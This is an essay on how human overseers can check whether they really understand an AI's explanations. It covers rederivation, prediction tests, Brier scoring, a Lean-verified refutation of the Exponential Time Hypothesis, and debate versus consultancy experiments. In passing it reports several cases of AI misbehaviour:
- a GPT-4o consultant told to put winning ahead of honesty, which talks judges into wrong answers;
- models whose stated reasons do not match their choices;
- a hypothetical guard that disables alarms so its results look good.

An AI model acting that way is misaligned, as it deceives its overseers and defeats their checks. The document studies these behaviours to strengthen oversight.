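In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to mistake a partial understanding of how something works for a complete one. In a typical demonstration, people rate how well they understand an everyday device such as a zip, write out step by step how it works, and then rate their understanding again, usually lower.

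Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, tested people who had just received an explanation, which is closer to an overseer's position. Trainee primary school teachers in Germany watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy, then rated from 1 to 5 how good the explanation was and how well they had understood the topic. In the first experiment, 88 of them then had 30 minutes to apply the video's four principles to new cases, such as a car driving up a hill. Their average rating fell from 3.60 to 3.30. Another 96 students, who had given the video an average of 3.59, did no task.

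Both groups then took a 20-question test, and both got about half the questions right. So the task made students less confident without making them more knowledgeable. It also made their ratings of their own understanding slightly better predictors of their scores, with a correlation of 0.36 among students who had done the task and 0.21 among those who had only watched. Even the higher correlation means that ratings accounted for just 13% of the variation in scores. Among the lower-scoring half of each group, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer found no significant relation between these ratings and test scores.

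A second experiment compared applying the video's principles to new cases with restating them. Ratings fell from 3.57 to 3.21 among the 30 students who applied the principles, and from 3.70 to 3.53 among the 36 who named them and explained them again with the video's own examples. The questionnaire changed a little between the two ratings, which may account for part of each fall, but not for the difference between the groups. That difference fits the idea that a parallel problem exposes gaps that restating does not. However, the students could rewatch the video while they worked, so restating was easier than it would be from memory.

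In that experiment, neither task left students able to judge themselves accurately, since the correlations between their self-ratings and their scores were too small to rule out chance. After a rederivation, an overseer therefore shouldn't stop at asking "Do you still think you understand it?" Someone also has to mark the written work, because that is the evidence of understanding.

Explanations of AI systems seem to produce the same illusion. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people, especially non-experts in the subject, overrated their understanding of an AI after reading explanations of individual decisions. They lowered their ratings after taking a test on how the AI worked.

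Mathematicians have long dealt with readers who can check every line of a proof without understanding it. To test a student's understanding, a teacher may ask for the proof's main idea, for the place where it uses a particular assumption, or for its method applied to another theorem. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes failing such a test. As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a handwritten proof of a result called the switching lemma and checked every step. When Fortnow presented the proof, his adviser, Michael Sipser, interrupted to ask for the intuition behind it, and Fortnow "had nothing".

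Most overseers never check an explanation that thoroughly. Fortnow came to understand the lemma only years later, while rederiving it with Sophie Laplante through a different proof.

Working through a badly written proof sometimes produces understanding. Fortnow recalls that the rough early versions of two other theorems forced a reader to understand the results well enough to explain them to others, and that another computer scientist, Noam Nisan, thought bad writing helped for this reason. If Nisan was right, an AI's polished explanation may teach an overseer less than a rough one, because it leaves nothing to work out. But this evidence is one person's recollections, and they include a counterexample. The manuscript of the switching lemma was also messy, and working through it did not give Fortnow the idea behind it.

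### When the rebuilt argument is wrong

Readers who have learned a wrong argument well can rebuild it perfectly. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) studied what people learn from wrong explanations of right answers. Its 160 participants, in four groups of 40, had to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart in photographs. After a short test that found no significant difference between the groups, they practised on 12 buildings. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4o's answer, which was always right, and some of them also read an explanation. The wrong explanations described features that don't belong to the building's style, for instance by attributing Art Deco features to an Art Nouveau building.

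Everyone then classified six new buildings without help and wrote a description of each style, which a language model scored for correctness.

| What people saw in practice | Correct in practice | Correct afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Right answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Right answer, correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
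| Right answer, wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations impair people's later work, but the evidence for this is weak. People who had read wrong explanations did 9 points worse afterwards than people who had read correct ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.085). Those who had read wrong explanations also did about as well as people who had seen only the answers, and 12 points better than people who had worked alone. Even with wrong explanations, seeing a dozen right answers evidently taught them something.

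The written descriptions are somewhat better evidence of harm. People who had read wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the answers, but not significantly worse than people who had no AI. Someone who attributes Art Deco features to Art Nouveau may be restating the AI's explanation accurately, and will pass if the tester marks the restatement against that explanation. The tester should mark it against the facts instead, but if nobody knows the facts independently, asking for a restatement tests only memory.

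Classifying new buildings is a parallel problem, and it separated the groups to some degree. On average, people who had read correct explanations got 4.4 of the six buildings right, and people who had read wrong ones got 3.8. That difference is too small to show which group any one person was in. To judge one overseer, a tester needs far more than six problems, or problems chosen so that the wrong method gives a clearly different answer, as with the lorry and the moped.

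Parallel problems are better at exposing empty explanations. Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, all participants saw the best age. A third also read a useful explanation, for example that someone likely to live long should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another third read an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 brings this person the most in the long run. Participants then worked through ten new cases with no explanations.

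In the new cases, the group with useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the group with empty explanations and 2.87 for the group with none. People given empty explanations were just as satisfied with the AI as those given useful ones, and people didn't rate the useful ones significantly higher for helping them understand. The test therefore distinguished useful explanations from empty ones, which satisfaction ratings did not. The evidence that useful explanations were better than none is less clear. The difference in error between those groups could be chance, but the group with useful explanations earned significantly more in bonuses for accuracy.

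Two of the three ratings in the experiment did correlate with performance. People who felt that the practice had prepared them, or that the explanations had helped, tended to make smaller errors. But they gave those ratings after seeing how far off each of their answers was on the ten test cases. They may have been reporting how well they scored rather than how well they felt they understood, so the result doesn't justify trusting an overseer's sense of understanding before a test.

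Even an overseer who rebuilds an argument well won't discover what the AI left out, or whether its explanation is faithful. Deriving the conclusion again without the explanation is a better way to catch false premises and omissions, provided the new derivation is independent. A colleague who looks up the distances in the report that misled the AI will repeat the AI's error. Another copy of the same model may also repeat it, because it had the same training.

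Rederivation also takes considerable time. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer's students had half an hour to work on an explanation that took less than eight minutes to watch. A fresh derivation can take as much work as doing the task without the AI, which removes most of the reason for using the AI.

### A proof that was correct before people understood it

In mathematics, a computer can determine whether a proof is correct while people are still struggling to understand it. This happened in October 2026 with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about how long computers must take to solve hard problems.

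The exponential time hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it holds if at least one of the three is in its named position. The goal is to determine whether some setting of the switches makes every rule hold. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, about 1,000 for ten switches, and each extra switch doubles the number. Some methods are faster than trying every setting, but Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method still needs exponential time, at least 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* above zero.

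On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted this, and published a proof along with a version that the proof-checking program Lean had verified. The proof describes a method whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is 2 raised to a constant times

*n* × (log log *n* ÷ √log *n*)

The part in brackets shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* however small *c* is.

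Two days later, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow had not verified the proof but judged it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Lean's check justifies that assumption because it doesn't depend on anyone finding the argument persuasive. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, took a similar view of an OpenAI proof in another area. Yuen had proved a weaker version of that theorem in 2016 and was better placed than almost anyone to follow the new proof, but still presumed it correct because of the Lean version and expected to need time to digest it.

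People took longer to understand the refutation. Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent completely unreadable, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). The outside experts produced a clearer version before publication, and a working group was still planning a proof that people could read in full. Anthropic published its own refutation, also verified in Lean, as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Its web page is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

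By the time Fortnow wrote, two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each posted a simpler proof, without trying for the fastest method. To simplify the proof this way, someone has to know which parts of the original are needed to refute the hypothesis and which only improve the speed. A new, simpler proof is therefore much better evidence of understanding than a report of having followed the old one, but only if a person did the simplifying, which an AI can now do too.

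A month after the first proofs, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. That same month, Siggy (2026), a blogger with a doctorate in physics, published a rough outline of the argument, based on graduate-level material, in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. The outline shows that the argument had become clear enough for an outsider to retell, but a restatement is weaker evidence of understanding than a new proof.

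Questions about what the theorem implies also separate people who understand it from people who only know that it is true. One question is whether computers can now find the shortest route through a set of cities faster than before. Fortnow explains that the new method brings no gain here, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many switches. Someone who knows only that the translation is possible might wrongly answer yes. Another question is whether the results that relied on the hypothesis are now false. They have lost their support, but they may still be true.

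A third question is how large a puzzle must be before the new method helps. OpenAI's paper does not give the figure, but Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* derives it from the choices made in that paper. Even the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules, a number 39,457 digits long. No computer could store such a puzzle. The formula gives a hint of why the threshold is so high. With base-2 logarithms and the constant left out, the part in brackets is still about 0.97 for a million switches and falls to about 0.05 only at Szeider's threshold. Someone who approved the theorem because it passed the Lean check would have been right, but might still have wrongly told a chip designer to expect faster software.

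### When the overseer could never have derived the result

Few people could have found that refutation, and many useful AI proposals will be too hard for the people who have to approve them to rederive. Requiring a full rederivation would mean rejecting all of these proposals. The overseer can still base approval on better evidence than having followed the explanation.

If a computer has checked a proof, the overseer can concentrate on what it proves. Szeider compared the statement Lean verified with the result OpenAI had intended and found it correct, though for a somewhat slower method than the paper's. This kind of check would also expose the gap in the payment program's proof. It takes some expertise, but much less than following the proof.

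Few plans or recommendations come with a proof that a computer can check. Without one, the overseer needs other people who could have derived the result. OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand and verify its proof, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. 许 reports that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis themselves, so they knew the subject and had no obvious reason to accept the proof without checking it carefully. But they were checking an argument they had been shown. Anthropic's refutation comes closer to a fresh derivation because another company's model produced it.

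An overseer can also rederive part of a result. Someone who couldn't plan the replacement of a whole fleet can still work out how much fuel replacing one van and one car would save. The overseer should choose parts that the conclusion depends on, before reading the AI's account of which steps are important. Success shows only that those parts are correct. As with a judge's spot checks, if a long argument has a single false step, it will probably be among the steps the overseer didn't check.

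When an overseer gets stuck, an AI can often supply the missing step, and Fortnow recommends this use of AI to people reading difficult proofs. But the overseer has then read another explanation, so the step doesn't count as rederived until they have redone it without help. Asking a different AI from the one that made the proposal is also safer.

Sometimes none of this is practical. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs and trusted their authors and the people who had presumably read them. An overseer may reasonably do the same, but should record whose judgement the approval relies on. If the overseer approves whatever a panel of experts approves, the overseer's approval gives no further evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1) to anyone who already knows the panel's verdict.

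## Testing by prediction: what the AI will do and what its strategy will cause

An overseer may be able to say what follows from a result they could never have derived. Suppose a clinic loses 30 appointments a day because patients don't turn up. Its staff have time to phone 50 patients a day, and an AI picks which ones. The AI explains that it picks patients who missed their last appointment, because people who forget once tend to forget again and a call will remind them.

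The clinic's manager can test this explanation with two kinds of forecast. In behaviour prediction, the manager looks at tomorrow's patients and says which ones the AI will pick. In consequence prediction, the manager says what will happen to attendance once the staff make the calls.

These forecasts expose different faults. Suppose the AI does pick patients by their missed appointments, but those patients stay away because they have no transport. The explanation is then faithful but unsound. The manager will predict the AI's choices correctly, but the calls will do very little to raise attendance. Suppose instead that patients do forget, but the AI picks whoever booked longest ago. Attendance may rise as the manager forecast, but the manager will often be wrong about whom the AI picks.

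### Predicting the AI with and without its explanation

Someone who predicts an AI well hasn't necessarily learned anything from its explanation. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a reader who knows the subject can score 90% by always predicting the right answer, with no idea of when the AI will go wrong. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, deal with this by having each reader predict twice:

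1. The AI answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester changes the question, for instance by swapping a word or adding a fact, and records the AI's answer to the new version.
3. The reader sees the original question, the AI's answer to it and the new question, and predicts the AI's new answer.
4. The reader sees the explanation as well, and predicts again.
5. The tester subtracts the share of correct predictions in step 3 from the share in step 4.

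A reader who already predicts well has little room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86% after people read the explanation, the normalised gain is 6 ÷ 20, meaning that errors fell by 30%. Some of the gain may come from thinking about the question a second time. A tester can check this by having another group predict twice without seeing the explanation.

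### Generality and precision

A true explanation can still give readers the wrong idea of the AI. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't often eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that it is not hard to find there.

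Chen and colleagues measure this with two numbers. A language model writes new questions related to the explanation, and readers say what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each. A question is *simulatable* if the explanation implies an answer to it. Then:

simulation precision = simulatable questions to which the AI gives the implied answer ÷ all simulatable questions

simulation generality = 1 − the average similarity between two simulatable questions

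Suppose an AI says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. The tester asks whether sparrows, penguins, ostriches and bats can fly. The explanation implies "yes" for the three birds and nothing about bats, so three questions are simulatable. If the AI answers "yes" for sparrows and "no" for penguins and ostriches, the explanation's precision is one third.

One way to measure similarity is to ignore common words such as "can", then divide the number of words two questions share by the number of different words in the pair. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three. The other pairs do too, so the average similarity is one third and the generality is two thirds. An explanation that applied only to near-copies of the original question would have a generality close to zero, and its precision would be weak evidence of how the AI behaves on other questions.

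On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%. When Chen and colleagues made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation.

Explanations that readers found more plausible were no better at helping them anticipate the AI. People rated plausibility by how factually correct and coherent each explanation seemed. Among explanations of the same question, the correlation between plausibility and precision was only about 0.02. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38, so noise in the ratings can't explain the lack of correlation with precision. These models are old, but the result bears directly on endorsement based on explanations.

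Most AI advice is longer than "yes" or "no", and a reader can't predict its exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the explanation into separate points and checks how many of them the AI follows on a new input. If GPT-4 Turbo explains that a news summary should include the key event and any quotations, its summary of another article should include that article's key event and quotations. Precision, the share of points the AI followed, was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions.

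The medical figures are less reliable, because GPT-4 Turbo also broke up the explanations, and annotators judged that it did so correctly only 57% of the time. Still, someone who read its reasons for one piece of medical advice would have predicted poorly what it would suggest to another patient with the same complaint.

### How much explanations improve predictions

Explanations helped AI judges considerably in Hong and Roth's experiment, which used the same kind of general-knowledge questions. Chain of thought, which the AI writes before its answer, raised the weaker judge's accuracy by 30.2 percentage points and the stronger judge's by 14.9. Post-hoc explanations, which the AI writes after its answer, raised accuracy by 31.5 and 15.6 points. Chain of thought therefore helped the judges no more than post-hoc explanations did. The judges could apparently decline to guess, so part of each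 gain may come from explanations making them more willing to answer.

People gained much less from explanations. The 28 volunteers raised their accuracy in predicting GPT-4 from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a detail in the explanation that sounded relevant but didn't determine the AI's answer. For instance, one noted that the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the AI would judge police officers to be in danger.

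The AI judge matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with about half for random guessing. A test of whether a human overseer can predict an AI therefore has to use humans.

The results also depended on how the tester had changed the questions. Before they saw any explanation, people were right 82% of the time when the tester had changed a word such as "all" or "some", and 36% of the time when the new question reversed an assumption in the old one. The weaker AI judge usually gained most when a key word had been replaced by a similar one, while the stronger judge's gains were among its largest when words like "all" had been changed. A tester who chose the questions after seeing these figures could make an explanation look useful or useless, so it is safer to choose them beforehand and to make them resemble the cases the AI will face.

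Chain of thought did much better in a later experiment, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026). Three small models answered questions about short passages, and an AI judge predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Chain of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with only 3 to 4 for post-hoc explanations.

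Much of that gain had little to do with the particular model. Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3 by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage, such as the fact that it never mentioned the thing in question.

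Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern with much stronger models. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differed in one or two respects. Every model's explanations helped AI predictors, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain for the leading models of each family fell only slightly, from 30–36% to 28–33%.

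Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. But an outsider's explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Any sensible explanation of why a patient probably has heart disease will help someone predict how a competent model will judge the next patient. Better predictions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

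Explanations that improve predictions on average can still be seriously misleading in some cases. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would choose to go straight again.

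Explanations may help least with unexpected behaviour, which most needs explaining. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real users' requests, then asked AI predictors whether a particular change to the request would change the behaviour. The models' own explanations didn't help the predictors. The researchers also trained models to explain themselves better. Those explanations helped weak predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, so they misled strong ones. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity didn't improve predictions.

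An overseer can find out what the AI will do on a changed input by running it, when that is possible. One of Karvonen's examples is a short function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigators renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. The original names had evidently misled it. An automated investigation that tries 5 to 15 such changes costs a dollar or two. An overseer who writes down a prediction before each run also tests their own understanding, which matters for inputs that nobody will run in advance.

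### When the explanation is partly wrong

Baer and colleagues' heatmap experiment, described earlier, is a direct test of how people's predictions suffer when an explanation is less faithful. Its 200 participants saw heatmaps of four grades:

| Share of the highlighted area that covered the deciding stretch | People | Correct predictions | People who named the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
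| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Accuracy fell significantly between the 85% and 70% grades, to little better than guessing, so it could hardly drop further after that. With fully correct heatmaps, some people predicted very well and others hardly better than chance. With the two worst grades, nobody scored above 75%.

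People's sense of understanding fell much less than their ability to predict. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the two worst grades of heatmap, 40% and 37% still agreed, although predictions were close to chance. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with prediction accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mostly not at all otherwise. So an overseer's sense of understanding was informative only when the explanation was right, and the overseer had no way of knowing when it was.

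The prediction test was far more informative, at least when someone passed it. With a pass mark of 16 correct predictions out of 20, 23 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps passed, and none of the 98 people with the two worst grades of heatmap did. Even if the true pass rate with bad heatmaps were 3%, about the highest rate consistent with these results, people would be 15 times as likely to pass with a correct heatmap. Failing is weaker evidence, because 28 of the 51 people with correct heatmaps also failed. The likelihood ratio for failing is 0.55, which lowers a 50% prior that the heatmap is correct to 35%. Passing also doesn't rule out a smaller fault, since at least eight people passed with the 85% heatmaps.

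Passing also doesn't show that someone can state the AI's rule. Only about half of those who passed with correct heatmaps could state it. With the 85% heatmaps, people who could state the rule often failed anyway, and only eight of those 17 passed. Every participant saw a heatmap, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a bad one is worse than none.

A pass shows that the overseer can predict what the AI will do on inputs like those in the test. The clinic's manager might correctly predict the AI's choices for 50 ordinary days and still not know what it will do on a day when half of the patient records fail to load. Even on ordinary days, the test may not distinguish a correct account of the AI from a wrong one. If most patients who missed their last appointment also booked long ago, a manager who thinks the AI relies on one of these facts when it relies on the other will still predict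 most of its choices correctly. The tester should therefore include many patients who fit one description but not the other.

### Forecasting what a strategy will cause

An AI's choices can be easy to predict and still be bad ones, so to find out whether a strategy will work, the overseer has to forecast events in the world. A tester can run this in the same two phases:

1. The tester reads the AI's explanation and lists events that would follow if it were sound, each with a date and a way to measure it. The list leaves out anything the explanation itself states.
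2. The overseer sees the strategy without the explanation, and gives each event a probability.
3. The overseer reads the explanation and gives each event a new probability.
4. When the dates arrive, someone checks what happened, using measurements the AI can't influence.
5. The tester scores both sets of forecasts.

If the AI's explanation includes a prediction that reminder calls will cut missed appointments from 30 a day to 20, a manager who forecasts 20 has shown only that they read it. Forecasts that depend on the reason the AI gives are a better test of understanding. If patients miss appointments because they forget, those who answer the call should turn up, however far away they live.

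The fourth step needs care because of cases like Christiano's network guard, which disables the alarms. An overseer who forecast "no alarms in June" would get a perfect score, even without knowing that the alarms were disabled.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. For each event, the tester takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares:

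Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they really believe.

Suppose the clinic's manager makes these forecasts in May for the month of June:

| Event | Before reading | After reading | Happened? | Squared error before | Squared error after |
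|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of the phoned patients who miss their appointment, fewer than a quarter had answered the call | 50% | 80% | No | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Phoned patients from over 10 km away miss no larger a share of appointments than those living nearer | 40% | 70% | No | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Patients answer at least 70% of the calls | 60% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Fewer than 20 patients complain about the calls | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
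| Average (Brier score) | | | | 0.165 | 0.325 |

The explanation made the manager's forecasts less accurate than before, and less accurate than saying 50% every time, even though the manager could have predicted every one of the AI's choices. In the table, the forecasts got worse on the two events that depended on patients forgetting. The second of these events suggests that travel is the real obstacle, which may explain the errors.

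Four forecasts are too few to judge an overseer by. If the first event had happened, the scores would have been 0.165 and 0.175, nearly a tie. An overseer who correctly gives events an 80% chance has a squared error of 0.04 four times out of five and 0.64 one time in five. That averages 0.16, but with four independent forecasts the score will typically be off by about 0.12. It takes 64 forecasts to reduce that to 0.03. The first two events in the table aren't independent, because both depend on whether patients forget.

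Forecasts can also come true for the wrong reason. Attendance might improve in June because of better weather. The clinic can guard against this by phoning a random half of the patients the AI picks and comparing their attendance with that of the other half.

Experts can misjudge how a plan will turn out even when they study it carefully. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out 43 research proposals that expert reviewers had already scored. An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the proposals, and human experts had written the other 19. Each proposal went to one researcher, who spent about 100 hours on average carrying it out. New reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing whether a human or the AI had proposed them.

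Before the researchers carried them out, the AI's proposals had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00 on a scale of 1 to 10, clearly higher than the 4.83 for the human proposals. Afterwards, the AI's proposals scored 4.13 and the human ones 4.78, though this difference could be chance.

The experiment is only a rough guide to consequence prediction, because the reviewers gave scores rather than probabilities, different people judged the plans before and after, and the AI model is old. Even so, the reviewers were specialists judging plans in their own field, and they overestimated the AI's plans by nearly two points. Their average for the human plans was about right. But Si and colleagues found that scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most comparisons, so the reviewers were not very good at telling which individual plans would succeed.

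### Late and rare harms

Some consequences arrive too late to affect the decision. Patients who get a call before every appointment may stop writing their appointments down. Attendance would look fine in June and collapse a year later, when the clinic could no longer afford the calls. The manager can approve the calls for a limited period and forecast an early sign of trouble, such as a fall in the share of patients who remember the appointment before they are called. This works only for harms that someone has anticipated and that give an early sign. Forecasts of other harms can't be scored in time for this approval, but their scores can still show how far to trust the same overseer's forecasts about the next strategy.

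The score barely penalizes an overseer who dismisses a rare harm. Suppose a strategy has a 1% chance of causing a disaster within a year. One overseer forecasts 1%, and another dismisses the possibility and forecasts 0%. If there is no disaster, which is 99% likely, the first overseer scores 0.0001 and the second scores a perfect 0. Averaged over all outcomes, the first overseer's score is only slightly better, at 0.0099 compared with 0.0100.

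Other scoring rules penalize false certainty more heavily. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, gives an infinite penalty to someone who forecast 0% for an event that then occurs. But the penalty comes only after a disaster, and a tester would need about 300 independent strategies with the same risk to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

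An overseer can get evidence sooner by forecasting a more common event that can lead to the harm. Suppose the clinic's worst risk is that a staff member phoning a patient reveals the appointment to a violent partner. That may never happen in a year of calls, but someone other than the patient might answer one call in 20. At 1,000 calls a month, the manager could check 50 times a month whether staff kept the appointment private. An overseer can also rehearse rare conditions instead of waiting for them. The manager could forecast what the AI will do if half of the records are missing, then delete half of them from a copy of the system and see. Neither method gives the probability of the disaster itself, and both miss dangers that nobody has imagined.

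### Forecasts that come from the AI

An overseer can get an excellent score without understanding the strategy by asking the AI for its forecasts and copying them. Some may do this unintentionally if they discuss the strategy with the AI and adopt its numbers.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an AI can contribute to a person's score. In the study, 991 people answered six questions about future events with an AI assistant to consult. One group's assistant was told to follow the methods of the best human forecasters. Another group's was told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often such events usually happen). A third group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

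The first two groups were both 24% to 28% more accurate than the third. Excluding one unusual question that had a large effect on the results, the gains were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. So people's scores improved even when they used an assistant that the researchers had set up to forecast badly. If an overseer forecasts well after talking to an AI, the AI's help may be the reason.

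The tester can separate the two by collecting the AI's forecasts privately and comparing them with the overseer's. An overseer who gives nearly the same numbers on every event may have copied them and, either way, adds little to what the AI's forecasts already show. The test is safer if the overseer commits to probabilities before discussing the events with any AI, and if the tester chooses events that the AI hasn't mentioned.

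The same precaution matters when several overseers make forecasts. Averaging many people's forecasts works well largely because the errors differ. Schoenegger and colleagues worried that forecasters who consulted the same AI would settle on similar numbers and lose this advantage. Their data didn't consistently show this effect, but the danger is greater when every overseer has read the same explanation, whether they are forecasting or giving approval.

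## Asking for the case against: debate and two-sided explanations

Overseers who rely on the same AI's explanation or forecasts tend to miss the same things. A second AI that has to argue against the proposal has an incentive to look for them. In the hospital example, an AI arguing for the old surgical method would have an incentive to point out that surgeons had used it for most of the severe cases, which the AI recommending the new method had no incentive to mention. The overseer could then check the records.

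Asking for the case against tests the claim but reveals little about the overseer's understanding. After hearing it, the overseer could correctly reject the new method and still be unable to explain how a method can do better with both mild and severe cases but worse overall. If a capable opponent searches hard and finds only weak objections, anyone who reads the exchange has some reason to trust the proposal, even if the overseer who approved it understood none of it.

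Researchers have mainly compared two set-ups. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge. In a consultancy, one AI argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which may be false. This judge is in much the same position as an overseer who reads a persuasive explanation without knowing whether the answer is right.

### How the two set-ups run

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried both on people judging claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. A debate ran as follows:

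1. The judge reads the claim, marks it true or false, and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. In the first round, one AI argues that the claim is true and another that it is false. Both cite sources, but the judge has to rely on the arguments alone. The judge then comments or puts a question to either AI.
3. In the second round, each AI attacks the other's case and answers the judge, who responds again.
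4. In the third round, both AIs make their closing arguments, and the judge responds once more.
5. The judge marks the claim again, with a new confidence and a written reason.

A consultancy began and ended the same way, but with only one AI in between:

1. The AI makes its opening case for the answer it was assigned, and the judge asks questions.
2. The AI answers the questions, and the judge asks more.
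3. The AI presents its final evidence.

GPT-4o played all the AI roles. When it acted as a consultant, it was told to put winning ahead of complete honesty, and it argued for the truth in about half of the consultancies.

### What one advisor's success is worth

The experiment produced 448 sessions of each kind. Judges were right about 61.4% of the claims before a consultancy and 60.0% after it. The net change was small because many judgments went from wrong to right and many others from right to wrong.

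In 223 consultancies, the AI argued against the judge's initial answer. It persuaded 74.7% of the judges who had started out wrong when it argued for the correct answer, and 50.7% of those who had started out right when it argued for a wrong one. The likelihood ratio for a judge being persuaded is therefore 74.7 ÷ 50.7, or about 1.5, which would raise a 50% prior that the AI is right to about 60%.

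But a 50% prior is too high here. The judges had some knowledge of their own, and when the AI disagreed with them, it was right only 37% of the time. That rose to 47% in the sessions where it persuaded them to switch, with 62 switches to the right answer and 71 to the wrong one.

The same figures show that listening to the AI made judges agree with it more often but made their agreement weaker evidence that it was right. Before the AI spoke, judges held its answer in 61.9% of the sessions where it was right and 39.1% of those where it was wrong, a ratio of 1.6. Afterwards, the shares were 83.9% and 62.6%, a ratio of 1.3.

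In one session, the judge assessed the claim that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the coronavirus. The claim was true, and the judge began 75% confident that it was. The AI mentioned a study suggesting that air conditioning had helped to carry droplets around a restaurant in Guangzhou, but argued that the direction of the airflow was to blame. The judge asked whether air conditioners recirculate air that can contain the virus. The AI agreed that they do, but said nobody had proved that this spreads infection. The judge ended 100% confident that the claim was false. An opponent could have pointed out that the claim was about carrying droplets and that the AI had just cited evidence for it.

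### What an opponent added

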